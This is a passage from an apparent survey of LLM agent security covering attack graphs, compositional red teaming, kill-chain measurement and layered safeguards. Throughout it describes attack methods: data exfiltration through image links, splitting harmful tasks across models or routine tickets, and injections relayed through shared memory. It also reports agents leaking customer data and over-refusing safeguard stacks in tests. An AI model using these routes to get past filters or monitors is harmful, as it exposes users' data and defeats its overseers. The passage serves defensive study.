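### Several ways out

*MATRA* (Van hamme, Vissers and colleagues, 2026) shows the problem of multiple exits in a more realistic setting, using OpenClaw. It starts with the harms an organisation most wants to avoid, then builds an attack tree for each. In its example, a developer uses OpenClaw to help run a booking service, including its customer support email, and a malicious customer wants other customers' records.

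The attacker must both manipulate the agent and get the data out. Manipulation is hard to prevent because the agent's job includes reading customers' email. The developer could run the agent's commands in a container with no network access, so they couldn't send data to an outside server. But OpenClaw's messaging tool runs outside the container, so the agent could still email the records. It could also put them in the address of an image in a Telegram reply, and the chat application would load that address automatically.

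Van hamme and colleagues rated each way of achieving a goal and gave the goal the rating of the easiest one. Since the attacker needed both manipulation and a way out, the harder of the two determined the overall likelihood. On their scale, the container alone left the risk at 9 (very high) because other ways out remained. Also restricting who could receive email and removing suspicious addresses from the agent's replies lowered it to 3 (moderate). The rating for manipulation stayed high throughout.

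These are expert ratings, not results from attacking the system with and without the controls, so they support the reasoning about exits more than the exact change in risk. The researchers acknowledge that their method may underestimate the risk when there are several moderately difficult routes.

The tree for damaged booking records had a different cut, which was to give the agent read-only access to the database so that it couldn't change them. This would also prevent an accident in which, without any attacker, the model wrote a database command that changed far more records than the developer intended.

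*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* calculates cuts for a scenario in which hidden instructions stay dormant until triggered, then cause destruction across many agents. Six conditions are common to every attack route, so removing any one of them blocks all the routes. One is the agent's authority to carry out the destructive action, which a reliable approval check outside the model could remove. Another is the failure to contain and recover from the damage, which protected offline backups could address, although they wouldn't prevent the first deletion.

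If defenders can't guarantee any of those controls, they have to combine measures to close the separate routes. One such combination, or cut, is isolating the channel that carries the trigger and stopping the spread between agents. Another is checking software releases, controlling what agents save to lasting storage, and stopping the spread. The two-part cut isn't necessarily easier than the three-part one because, according to the analysis, "not every mathematical cut is equally enforceable".

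### When the model's response is uncertain

MulVAL's rules suit flaws that reliably give an attacker the same result. A language model may follow an injected instruction in one run and ignore it in another, so a rule of the form "if these conditions hold, the attack succeeds" is often wrong for a single attempt.

One reply is to read the rule as "the attack could succeed". This reading is sensible for a defender looking for cuts in the graph, since an attacker can usually try again. It also favours controls that work whatever the model does. If the software blocks an assistant from sending data out, the attacker can't use that route even after a successful injection.

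ATAG's treatment of filters is harder to defend, because its rule for prompt injection stops applying once an agent has an input filter, as though the filter caught every attack. EchoLeak got past one such filter. A filter that only makes an attack less likely should not count as closing a route. Willison makes the same point about products that advertise catching 95% of attacks, a rate he calls "very much a failing grade" in web security.

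Another approach attaches probabilities to the facts. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (2026) does this for the actions an agent takes during a task. In one example, the agent tries to remove sensitive information from a file and then combines the result with other data. The removal may have failed, so the system calculates how likely the combined file is to be sensitive. This probability is more informative than a yes or no, provided someone can estimate the starting probabilities.

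MulVAL's assumption that attackers keep what they gain also fits agents less well. Injected instructions may disappear when the session ends, so an attack that needs two sessions could fail halfway. A graph that ignores this will include some routes that no longer work. Including them is safer for a defender than leaving out a real route, but it can lead to unnecessary restrictions.

### When the agent chooses its tools

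A conventional program generally has a fixed set of paths through its code, whereas an agent decides which tools to use while it works, and its owner may connect new ones later. A developer can still build a graph in advance by including every tool the agent has permission to use. That graph will contain many routes that no ordinary task follows, but an attacker may be able to steer the agent onto them.

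Several newer systems instead build a graph of how data moves while the agent runs. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (2026) describes a graph that starts with the user and the first agent. Each time an agent calls a tool, the system adds the tool and the details of the call, then any result. In an application with one agent for text messages and another for phone settings, this graph can help detect when a message from outside is about to cause a change in the settings.

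This graph resets at the end of each round, which keeps it small. But if an agent saves hostile text in one round and reads it in another, the graph may no longer link that text to the attacker unless the application records where saved text came from. The persistence stage of an attack depends on this kind of gap.

*Aligning Provenance with Authorization* (2026) checks whether the information in a tool call came from a source that the user's request authorises. If a user asks an agent to book a flight, the flight details should come from the flight search and not from a stranger's email. The check fails if an attacker has corrupted the flight search itself, because the details then come from the expected place. It also relies on a language model to work out where information came from, and the model can get this wrong. The design covers only one agent at a time, so it can't follow hostile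 text from one agent to another, which ATAG is meant to do.

*AGATE* (2026) looks for harmful combinations of actions that may each be legitimate, such as reading a file, changing a configuration and installing software. It works in the harness, the software that passes the model's tool requests to the computer. The harness is a good place to block an action because the model's requests go through it, but it may not detect what a remote service does after receiving a request.

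A graph built during a task can account for the tools an agent actually chose, which can help software stop a particular action. It can't show the owner all the routes that were available before the task began, so the owner still needs a graph built beforehand to decide which permissions to grant.

### Missing entries and hand-written rules

The shortage of standard entries for flaws is most serious for the models themselves, since the software around them is better documented. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (2026) classifies 470 published security advisories for OpenClaw alone, including failures in how it checks commands and identifies users. An attack graph could use many of the flaws they describe, much as MulVAL used flaws in web servers.

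An advisory can identify the affected versions of a program and the version that fixes the flaw, but prompt injection has no comparable fix. OWASP is developing a scoring system for the risks of agents, which could help organisations compare them, but a severity score doesn't specify the conditions that an attack-graph rule needs. Van hamme and colleagues avoid much of the problem by rating injection as likely wherever an agent must read outsiders' text. That seems reasonable for deciding what an agent is permitted to do, though it does little to help a developer choose between two models.

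Someone must also write the rules. *Finding Software Supply Chain Attack Paths with Logical Attack Graphs* (2025) applies MulVAL to how software is built and distributed. But *Automating Attack Graph Construction for Agentic Pentesting* (2026) notes that each new area still takes substantial engineering work, and experiments with having an AI system write rules from ordinary language. *An Automated Framework for Extracting Reachable Attack Chains from Cyber Threat Intelligence* (2026) extracts the conditions and results of attacks from published threat reports and turns them into rules.

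Automation could make rules much less work to write, but it doesn't ensure that they are right. A program that reads about the attack on the email responder could easily repeat ATAG's mistake of treating a helpful earlier step as a necessary one. Rules drawn from reports also cover only reported attacks.

### Size and the inventory

Working with facts instead of complete states limits how fast a graph grows, but the number of routes can still grow much faster. If an attack has ten steps with two options at each, the graph needs only 20 options, but they form 1,024 routes. ATAG lists and scores each route separately, and Gandhi and colleagues leave its performance on larger applications to future work. A defender who only needs a cut can avoid listing every route. Van hamme and colleagues also reduce the work by building trees only for the most serious harms, which leaves out lesser ones.

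A complete inventory of components and permissions is harder to get. The OpenClaw analysis depended on knowing that Telegram loads images automatically. EchoLeak used a Microsoft Teams service that was on an approved list, and someone drawing a diagram of Copilot could easily have overlooked that service. If the inventory omits such a connection, even perfect rules won't reveal the attack route through it.

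*AgentLens* (2026) builds a graph of an agent's components, showing how they call one another and exchange data. It marks components that may have weaknesses and judges which attack routes are possible given the agent's built-in safeguards. Those routes then guide tests of the agent. The tests can show that a route doesn't work in practice, but they are less likely to reveal a connection that the graph omits.

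Van hamme and colleagues accept that their trees are limited by what the analyst knows, but argue that the structure makes it easy to find which parts need updating when a new technique appears. The structure helps less when the system changes without the analyst knowing. Ou and colleagues recommended that administrators rescan each machine whenever its configuration changed and then rerun the analysis. For a personal agent, that could mean a new analysis every time its owner connects another tool.

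## Red teaming that tests combinations of weaknesses

Finding out whether a route in an attack graph works requires trying it. Red teaming is authorised testing in which people or programs play the attacker. Testers of language models often send one harmful request to one model and check whether it refuses.

Testing requests one at a time can't find a harm that no single request contains. *X-AgentRed* (Jung, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated case in which a user asked an agent to sort out a disputed subscription and send the billing team a summary. The agent gathered the customer's contact details, purchases and refunds from several services, then posted them in a chat channel that an outside debt-collection company could read. Nothing in the user's request was harmful, and looking up each record was part of the job.

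Compositional red teaming tests weaknesses or actions in combination instead of one at a time. Theoretical results support this approach. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) proves that two agents can reach a forbidden goal together even if neither can reach it alone. This can happen when the goal requires two abilities and each agent has one of them. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) constructs pairs of agents that are each safe on every input but unsafe together. Passing every separate test therefore can't guarantee that the whole system is safe, but the proofs don't show how often real systems fail this way.

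To measure how much a combination of weaknesses contributes to a harm, testers also need to attempt the same harm without the combination. Otherwise they may attribute to the combination a failure that a single request would have produced. Researchers have tested sequences of individually harmless actions, groups of models that are each safe alone, and model weaknesses combined with ordinary software weaknesses.

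### Actions that are harmless on their own

In *STAC*, Li, He and colleagues (2025) studied sequences of tool calls. In their example, an agent compresses a document to save space, deletes the original because a copy exists, and later clears out old archives, which destroys the only copy. Their software generated sequences of two to six tool calls and checked that each one ran in a simulated environment, such as a bank or an office. It then gave the agent a conversation history in which every step but the last had already happened. An automated attacker had up to three attempts to get the agent to take the last step.

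Across 483 cases and eight agents, the attack succeeded 91.2% of the time on average. The success rate exceeded 90% for seven of the agents, and the eighth sometimes wasn't capable enough to finish the task.

When the researchers made only the final request in 390 of the cases, without the history, it succeeded 72.8% of the time, compared with 95.1% for the full sequence. So in most of these cases the agent would have done the harmful thing if simply asked, and the combination added about 22 points. That figure may overstate the effect of the combination, because the full attack was allowed three attempts and the single request only one. Over all 483 cases, the full attack's average success rate was 80.0% after the first attempt, so some of its advantage came from retrying.

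The supplied history is another limitation, because a real attacker would have to get the agent to take each earlier step or forge a record of it. Li and colleagues also tried the method on real file and browser tools with GPT-4.1 as the agent. Prepared sequences succeeded 35.5% of the time, compared with 12.5% when the attacker improvised. But there were only 32 tasks, so the difference is roughly 11 successes against 4. The success rate was lower than in the simulations, but the attacker also knew less about the system, so the drop doesn't by itself show that real tools are harder to attack.

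Jung and colleagues re-ran the STAC method in October 2026 on four newer models, in a simulated set of 30 services with 914 tools. This time the agent had to carry out the whole sequence itself. A scenario counted as harmful only if two AI judges agreed that harm had occurred and that the user's requests were innocent. The method caused harm in 6.0% of scenarios with Claude Opus 4.8 and 14.0% with GPT-5.6 Sol, and the rates for the other two models were in between.

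The newer test is much stricter, so its result of around 10% does not show a fall from the earlier 91%. Jung and colleagues' own method, which uses a graph of which tools make other tools usable, caused harm in 7.6% to 31.6% of scenarios, so the STAC figures understate what these models can be led to do. The judges found evidence of harm in only 1.1% of scenarios after the user's first request, compared with 19.2% by the end of the conversation, so a tester who stopped after one exchange would have missed nearly all of it.

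*MOSAIC-Bench* (Steinberg and Gal, 2026) provides stronger evidence that the combination itself matters. The researchers gave coding agents sequences of three tickets, which are short work orders for programmers. In each of the 199 sequences, the tickets look routine but together introduce a security flaw. The attacker is whoever writes the tickets. Nine agents produced exploitable software 53.3% to 85.9% of the time and refused only twice in all the tests. When the researchers asked four of the same agents for the flaw directly, they produced it 0% to 20.4% of the time. The Claude models mostly refused, while OpenAI's mostly wrote a safe version instead.

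These results don't depend on an AI judge. A program attacked the finished software, and the attack either worked or didn't.

The comparison changes two things at once, though, because the direct request both came in one piece and revealed its purpose. To separate these effects, Steinberg and Gal let the agents remember the earlier tickets while working on the later ones. They report that this closed about half of the gap at the median. But for the four agents that also received direct requests, success fell by only 2 to 23 points, at most about a third of the gap. A longer memory would therefore not be enough to fix the problem, most of which remained when the agent could see all three tickets, presumably because nothing in them revealed their purpose.

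The rates also apply to well-made attacks rather than ordinary programming work. The researchers checked that the tickets in each candidate sequence looked routine and that the finished flaw was exploitable, and they kept about half of the sequences.

### Models that are each safe alone

An attacker can also divide a task between models. *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) tested this when Claude 3 was current. The strong models refused harmful requests, while the weaker open models usually complied but did the work badly. The attacker therefore gave the difficult, harmless part of a task to a strong model and the easy, harmful part to a weak one. The strong model didn't refuse because its part of the task was harmless.

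In one test, the attacker wanted working code with a deliberate security flaw. The table gives the success rates over 300 examples.

| Weaker model | Alone, single request | Alone, task divided | Combined with Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0% | 0% | 10.0% |
| Llama 2 13B | 0% | 0% | 4.0% |
| Llama 2 70B | 2.0% | 3.3% | 42.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 24.3% | 17.0% | 49.7% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 25.3% | 16.3% | 31.3% |

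Claude 3 Opus never succeeded alone. When the same weak model did both parts of the work (the "task divided" condition), Llama 2 70B barely improved and the two Mistral models did worse, so the gain came from using two models rather than from splitting the task.

In the best-known result, the success rate for Llama 2 70B rose from at most 3.3% to 43%. Mixtral's rose by only six points. Each Mistral model also succeeded about a quarter of the time on its own, so "safe" describes them only loosely.

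Claude wrote the programming tasks, and GPT-4 judged whether the code worked and contained the flaw. Jones and colleagues accepted both as limitations, because having experts check 12,000 outputs would have cost too much. In a separate test with explicit images, they judged the images themselves without knowing which models had made them. Combined models succeeded in 14% to 54% of attempts, depending on the type of scene, and single models in 12% at most. But the researchers did not try hard to jailbreak the strong models, so a good jailbreak might have worked as well as the combination.

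*Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi et al., 2025) later tested this kind of attack on newer models, including GPT-5. It used 50 multiple-choice biology questions that safety-trained models refused and weak models got wrong. When asked directly, GPT-5 refused most of the questions and answered only 1.3% correctly, which is worse than guessing. Dividing the questions raised this to between 45% and 51%. The weaker model alone is a fairer baseline, and it scored about as well as guessing.

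An attacker may not need both models at the time of the attack. *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs* (Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues, 2026) found that training an open model on a safeguarded model's harmless answers closed about 40% of the gap in harmful capability between the open model and an unrestricted frontier model.

A developer testing a model before release can't include models that other companies haven't released yet, and each new model creates new combinations. Jones and colleagues therefore recommend that developers keep testing for as long as a model is in use. The developer also sees only the part of the work that its own model does. Brown and colleagues found that tracking each user's requests over time made these attacks easier to detect, although an attacker could weaken the detection by mixing in harmless requests.

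Some products combine models themselves. Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex can both hand work to a sub-agent, which may be a cheaper model. Wang and Mannby (2026), in *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent*, put forged records among genuine files and asked the products questions about 180 fictional facts. The forgeries had visible signs that something was wrong. In one test with Claude Code, Opus 5 accepted one false answer when it read the files itself, and 75 when the smaller Haiku 4.5 read them and reported back. It accepted none when the sub-agent was another copy of Opus 5.

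That last comparison rules out delegation alone as the cause. Haiku's reports mentioned the missing proof of origin in only 96 of the 180 cases, so Opus 5 often had no reason to be suspicious.

The results only partly support Wang and Mannby's conclusion that a system is as safe as its weakest agent. Haiku accepted the false answer 136 times when working alone, so having Opus 5 in charge roughly halved the failures. But Opus 5 was also unreliable on its own, accepting the false answer 175 times out of 180 when the researchers removed the visible signs from another type of forgery. The researchers also made the products delegate in these tests, so the figures don't show how often ordinary users would meet the problem.

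*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) advises organisations that deploy several agents to test how they behave together, even if evaluators have found each one safe. According to *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), this means running all the agents and their infrastructure together in a controlled environment for many rounds of interaction, because some failures take time to develop.

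### How a whole-system exercise works

Testing a complete product can also reveal attacks that combine a weakness in the model with an ordinary software weakness, as the suspected attack on Cline did. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) describes how Microsoft's AI red team approaches such testing. By October 2024, the team had carried out more than 80 operations covering over 100 products.

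The team sets the scope by asking what the system can do and where people will use it, identifying the serious harms that could result, and working back to the ways someone could cause them. A list of attacks on the model would be a poor starting point because the same model might help with creative writing in one product and summarise patient records in another. The team also acts as ordinary users who run into a failure by accident.

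In one operation, the testers used prompt injections to learn which internal functions an application had. They then used an indirect injection to get the model to write a script that called those functions, and ran the script to extract private user data. Testing the model alone could have shown only that it wrote a script, and testing just the other software might never have produced that script.

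Another operation found a serious weakness outside the model. A video-processing application included an outdated component that an attacker could exploit with a malicious file to reach internal systems. The developers updated the component and moved it to an environment without network access. Moving it is the more durable fix because it would also limit the damage from future flaws in the component.

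Bullwinkel and colleagues advise assuming that a model given untrusted input will "produce arbitrary output" and reveal any private information in that input. Testers can then start an exercise as though the model has already failed and examine what the surrounding software would allow. Security teams have long tested company networks in a similar way, by giving testers a foothold inside. Starting this way saves time, and the findings remain useful after the developer updates the model. It doesn't measure how likely the first failure is, so it doesn't replace tests of the model.

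When testers set the scope this way, success means causing the harm they chose at the start, such as private data leaving the company. Getting the model to write something forbidden is only a step towards that harm. A single success is weak evidence of how serious the problem is, since a model may respond differently to the same input next time. Microsoft's team uses automated tools to repeat attacks and estimate how often they work.

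For each finding, the team records the system, the person the testers were imitating, the steps they took, the weaknesses that made the attack possible, and the impact. Where possible, it labels the steps with techniques from ATT&CK and ATLAS. One finding can include several steps and weaknesses, and a single weakness may need more than one fix.

Reporting a serious chain as a single finding keeps it from being treated as several minor bugs. In Cline's case, separate reports about the agent's ability to run commands and about the shared file store might not have seemed urgent, and different people might have given each a low priority. A single finding that a stranger could publish a new version of Cline would have been much harder to postpone.

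The five headings don't record which weakness made each later step possible, so a developer may still fix a weakness that the attacker could do without. An attack flow could add that information.

Microsoft's account gives no success rates and doesn't compare whole-system exercises with separate tests of the same products. Its cases show that whole-system exercises find problems that tests of a model would miss, but not how many additional serious problems they find or whether the extra findings justify the work.

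### Too many combinations

No one can test every combination. The 914 tools in Jung and colleagues' environment can form about 835,000 ordered pairs and about 640 trillion sequences of five. Most would do nothing interesting, but testers have to decide which to skip.

Red teamers can ask a language model for promising sequences, but it may keep choosing familiar tools. In Jung and colleagues' tests, the STAC method used an average of 13.9% of the available tools. Their own graph-based method used 41.5%, still less than half.

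The graph links tools in pairs, and *Safety is Non-Compositional* shows that such a graph can't represent a harm that needs several conditions at once (an AND condition). Jung and colleagues partly address this by letting each scenario supply whatever else a step needs, but the search may still miss a harm that requires two separate preparations.

*Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution* (2026) compares these failures to software faults that appear only under particular combinations of settings. Engineers were looking for them long before language models, using combinatorial testing, which usually tries all combinations of a few settings rather than every possible combination. This could help with a fixed set of tools, but it is harder to apply when the order of the steps and the content of a conversation also matter.

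Testing longer sequences isn't necessarily better. Jung and colleagues found that harm did not rise consistently with a sequence's planned length. They suggest that extra steps may give safety checks more chances to detect a problem.

### Errors by automated judges and attackers

Researchers use AI judges because large tests produce too many results for people to read, but the choice of judge can greatly change the findings. Jung and colleagues counted a scenario as harmful only if both of their judges did. Accepting either judge's verdict would have raised the harm rates by 15 to 30 points, including from 19.6% to 50.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The Claude judge also reported more harm than the GPT judge for every model except the Claude one. This could be favouritism or coincidence, but it is a good reason not to use one company's model as the only judge.

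Technical tasks are particularly hard to judge. Kaunismaa and colleagues planted realistic mistakes in technical answers to test automated grading. Keyword scoring caught 10.5% of them, and a more careful comparison by a language model caught 50.9%. A judge that misses such mistakes will count failed attacks as successes. Bullwinkel and colleagues found AI judges adequate for simple questions, such as whether a response contains hate speech, but relied on human experts in specialised fields.

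Testing with automated attackers leads to the opposite error, because they can fail where a person would succeed. Li and colleagues added safety instructions to GPT-4.1 and let an automated attacker try to get round them. When they then showed the attacker the exact wording, its success rate fell by 7 to 10 percentage points. An attacker should never do worse with more information, since it could ignore the extra information. The result suggests that this attacker was well short of the best possible one, and that a defence that holds against it may not hold against a skilled person.

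### Simulations and old attacks

Most of these tests use simulated tools, partly to avoid deleting real files or sending real money. In Jung and colleagues' environment, Claude Opus 4.8 wrote the response to every tool call. In one scenario, an agent started 5,000 processes on a small simulated server, which then reported running out of memory. A real server might have rejected the request, and a real company might have set a limit on it. The simulation could also make an agent look safer than it is by returning an error where a real service would have accepted the call.

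Steinberg and Gal avoided this by running real software in isolated containers. That is fairly easy for code but much harder for a system that combines a company's email, payments and customer records.

Published attacks also go out of date. Newer models have replaced all eight agents in the original STAC tests and the strong models that Jones and colleagues used. Developers can test their defences on sequences that researchers have released. Li and colleagues note that one defence greatly reduced the success of their published sequences, but its developers tested it by replaying fixed copies, not against an attacker who could change plans. Such results may therefore be weak evidence of how well a defence would stop new sequences.

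Whole-system findings can expire even faster because, like an attack graph, they depend on a product's tools, permissions and settings.

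## Measuring where a chain breaks and whether defences add up

Most tests of attacks on AI systems measure an attack success rate, the share of test attacks that reach the attacker's goal. A rate of 0% is hard to interpret by itself. The agent may have read the attacker's instructions and ignored them, or passed them to a second agent that ignored them. It may also have failed to open the document that contained them, in which case the attack did not test its defences.

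### Tracking a marker through the stages

Wang (2026), in *Kill-Chain Canaries*, told these outcomes apart by putting a marker, a random string of characters, in the hostile text and searching for it at four stages:

1. Exposed: the marker enters an agent's context window.
2. Persisted: the agent writes the marker to shared memory.
3. Relayed: a second agent reads the marker from that memory.
4. Executed: the second agent includes the marker in a report it sends out.

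The study covers 950 runs with GPT-4o-mini, GPT-5-mini, DeepSeek, Claude Haiku and Claude Sonnet. The task in every run was to summarise a document and email the result.

In the tests with ordinary text, exposure was 100% for all five models, so every difference between them arose later in the chain. In the relay test, where one agent saves notes for another, the two Claude models left the marker out of their notes all 40 times. GPT-5-mini passed it on 3 times out of 20, and GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek passed it on every time. The Claude models had read the hostile instructions, but the second agent never received them.

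That protection seems to depend on the model's position among the agents. When Claude Haiku was the second agent and read notes that GPT-4o-mini had contaminated, it sent out the marker in two of three runs. Wang suggests that Claude filters what it writes to memory but trusts what it reads there. Three runs are too few to establish this, but they do show that Haiku isn't immune.

A single rate can also hide differences between entry channels. DeepSeek followed the attacker in 0 of 24 runs when the instructions came through memory and in 8 of 8 when they came through a stream of tool results. Pooling these runs gives 25%, which is far from the rate for either channel. A developer who tested only the memory channel would have thought the model was safe.

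The defences had the same problem. Wang tested a filter on memory writes, an injection detector, a method of marking untrusted text, and a combination of them. Each failed on at least one channel, even though nobody had adapted the attacks to it. The detector, for example, made no difference when the instructions arrived in a PDF, because it examined the requests that an agent sent to its tools and not incoming documents. With the filter on memory writes, no PDF attack succeeded in 12 runs, but the filter can't stop an instruction that an agent acts on without saving.

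GPT-5-mini had an attack success rate of 0% in the PDF tests, but only because it never opened a PDF. It failed at the user's task in all 18 runs. Someone who saw only that rate could have ranked it alongside Claude.

These results are better evidence for measuring stages and channels separately than for ranking models. The PDF tests had three runs per combination, and GPT-5-mini's 3 of 20 is consistent with a true rate of about 5% to 36%. The attacks were undisguised commands, the models are older, and Wang left out models designed for extended reasoning.

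Work on email agents also supports measuring by stage. *Prompt Injection Detection for Email Agents Through Attack Chain Modeling* (2026) divides an attack into five stages: retrieving the hostile email, getting past a defence, calling a tool, passing a check on the details of that call, and completing the attack. Some stages were much harder than others. The paper also found that randomly splitting a collection of attacks into training and test sets can make a detector look much better than it is, probably because close variants of the same attack end up in both.

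### The arithmetic of a chain

The probability that an attack completes a chain is the product of the probabilities of its stages, each calculated for the cases in which all earlier stages succeeded:

P(attack succeeds) = P(exposed) × P(persisted, given exposed) × P(relayed, given the first two) × P(executed, given the first three)

In the relay test, GPT-5-mini was always exposed and wrote the marker to memory 15% of the time. Once written, the marker always passed through the last two stages, so the final rate was 1 × 0.15 × 1 × 1 = 15%.

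The word "given" matters because a stage may be easier or harder depending on how the attack reached it. In the PDF tests, GPT-4o-mini as the second agent sent out the marker in none of three runs when another copy of GPT-4o-mini had written the notes, and in three of three when DeepSeek had written them. Wang thinks DeepSeek may have copied the instructions word for word while GPT-4o-mini paraphrased them. If so, the attack has no single success rate against GPT-4o-mini at this stage, and a developer can't reuse a figure from one chain in another.

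The same arithmetic is the usual argument for layering safeguards. Suppose an attack has to get past three filters (an AND condition in an attack graph), and each filter lets 15% of attacks through. If the filters fail independently, together they let through 0.15 × 0.15 × 0.15, or about 0.3% of attacks, the same as a single filter that blocks 99.7%.

But this calculation uses each filter's rate on all attacks, when the second filter faces only the attacks that got past the first. Those may be unusually well disguised, and what fooled one filter may well fool the next. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the exact formula for two layers that examine the same input. If the layers let through shares p₁ and p₂, and the correlation between their failures is ρ, then:

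P(both fail) = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

If two filters each let through 15% of attacks, together they let through 2.3% when their failures are uncorrelated and 8.6% when the correlation is 0.5. When the correlation is 1, they let through 15%, so the second filter adds nothing. The benefit of another layer therefore depends on how correlated its failures are with those of the existing layers, which can't be worked out from each layer's separate success rate.

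### Do layers miss the same attacks?

In *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, Yang (2026) measured how often safeguards fail together when they check an agent's actions before the agent takes them. One safeguard was a set of 174 text patterns, and the others were language models acting as judges. The test set contained 1,119 proposed actions, 560 of which a safeguard should block.

| Pair of safeguards | Missed by each alone | Expected joint misses if independent | Actual joint misses |
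|---|---|---|---|
| Text patterns and an AI judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% (7 of 560) |
| Two AI judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% (29 of 560) |

Yang converts such results into the number of independent layers that would have done equally well, by dividing the logarithm of the joint miss rate by the logarithm of the average single miss rate (a geometric mean). For the two judges this is ln 0.052 ÷ ln 0.105, or about 1.3, so the second judge added only roughly a third of an independent layer. On a stricter count, any two judges were equivalent to 1.2–1.4 layers, and the patterns plus one judge were equivalent to 1.9–2.1. Choosing judges from different companies made little difference.

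Part of the overlap comes from harmful actions that are hard for any judge to recognise. Yang estimates this part at 32% to 62%, depending on the method, so it's unclear from the data how much comes from something the models share, such as similar training.

An independent safeguard can still perform poorly. The text patterns missed 46 of 87 harmful cases in a set of actions involving cloud services and passwords, which they were not written for. Yang then added patterns for cloud services, which lowered the patterns' overall miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%, but the new patterns caught nothing that any group of three judges had let through. Testing the patterns alone would have shown a clear improvement, even though the complete stack was no safer.

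The figures also depend on what counts as stopping an attack. One judge flagged 47 of the 560 harmful actions for human review. Its miss rate was 1.4% if these count as catches and 9.8% if they don't. The 1.4% figure is appropriate only if someone reviews each flagged action and makes the right decision.

Nobody in Yang's study was trying to get past the safeguards. Someone who knew the patterns could write an action that matches none of them, so the near-independence in the table may not hold against a determined attacker. Yang also reports only that the tests found no sign of a connection between the patterns and the judges, which doesn't prove that they are independent.

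### Testing the whole stack

Alotaibi and Ahmed did include an attacker who adapted to the safeguards. They put seven layers around Vicuna-7B, an open model from 2023, and attacked each layer separately. One layer, a classifier built to recognise harmful requests and answers, reduced attack success from 74% to 3%. Five others had almost no effect. The classifier was so much stronger than the rest that testing all seven together showed little about how layers combine, so they also tested the other six without it.

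They counted the harmful requests that had succeeded against each of the six layers in separate tests, which suggested that 47% would succeed against all six together. When they attacked the combined layers, 57% succeeded. The best single layer let through 65%, so combining the layers helped, but it lowered the success rate by less than half as much as the separate tests had suggested.

Correlated failures can't fully explain that gap, because the 47% came from counting actual overlaps and did not assume independence. The layers also affected one another. Some changed the prompt or how the model generated its answer, so later layers received different inputs than in separate tests. The assembled stack also did worse than predicted on Llama 2, which refuses more readily, at 6.3% against a predicted 1.3%.

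Stacking also made the model much less useful. Based on the separate tests, the seven layers together were expected to refuse 60 of 100 harmless requests. They refused 83, including 23 that no single layer had refused. On another set of harmless prompts, the stack refused 398 of 400. A company could not sell an assistant like that, and comparing attack success rates alone would not have revealed the problem.

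Even the strong classifier's result depended on the attack. A second kind of attack got past it 19% of the time, using about a thirtieth of the first attack's search budget. Both target models are small and old by the standards of late 2026, so these percentages don't apply to current products. But current products also combine layers that can affect one another.

McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2026), in *STACK*, likewise found a layered pipeline much weaker against attacks designed for it than standard tests suggested.

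An extra defence can make an agent easier to hijack. *Your Agent is More Brittle Than You Think* (2026) reports that several defences had this effect and attributes it to distraction. Even without defences, the agent in its experiments, based on Qwen 2.5 14B, followed one type of injected instruction in all 144 attempts.

Some combinations of defences clearly help. In *Beyond Single-Model Injection* (2026), four changes to the design of a six-agent system together reduced injection success from 31.2% to 4.2%. That total doesn't show whether the changes acted as independent layers. Four independent layers that each let through about 61% of attacks would produce the same reduction as one layer that let through 13% and three that did nothing. To tell these cases apart, a tester has to remove the layers one at a time and measure the system again.

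### When the attacker can try again

The calculations so far are for a single attempt. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^n. The three filters that together let through 0.3% would then have about a 95% chance of failing at least once in a thousand attempts.

Developers now publish enough results to check this formula. In a benchmark by the security company Gray Swan, strong injections against Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded on the first attempt 4.7% of the time, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, a report on the model's tests, gives results for up to 200 attempts. The table compares the formula's predictions with the actual results. "Probes" are an added safeguard that inspects tool-call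 results before the model acts on them.

| Test | Success per attempt | Attempts | Predicted by formula | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, Gray Swan benchmark | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, Gray Swan benchmark | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, injection benchmark | 3.1% | 15 | 38% | 20.0% |
| Claude Opus 5, coding | 0.56% | 200 | 67% | 33% (13 of 40 scenarios) |
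| Claude Opus 5, coding with probes | 0.18% | 200 | 30% | 10% (4 of 40 scenarios) |
| Claude Opus 5, operating a computer | 0.54% | 200 | 66% | 7% (1 of 14 scenarios) |

The formula overestimated every time, sometimes by a lot. The last row shows why. Attacks on Opus 5 succeeded in about 15 of 2,800 attempts, all in the same scenario. The success rate in that scenario was about 7.5%, while none of the 2,600 attempts on the other 13 scenarios succeeded. Applying the formula to the overall average of 0.54% spreads the risk over tasks that the attacker may have no way to break.

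This is good news for someone whose assistant resembles the 13 scenarios but bad news if it resembles the other one, so developers should publish results for each scenario as well as the average.

The formula can also underestimate the danger. It assumes that attackers learn nothing from failure, but they read refusals and change their approach. It also treats each success as luck, but an attacker who finds a jailbreak that works reliably can reuse it, and the original p no longer applies.

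Other circumstances favour the defender. Anthropic points out that real attackers usually don't know exactly what system they are attacking, and that repeated attempts make detection more likely. The defender can therefore partly control how many attempts an attacker gets. A person typing into a chatbot may lose their account after a few dozen suspicious requests, but someone who puts hostile text on a thousand web pages risks very little.

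### Tests of current safeguards

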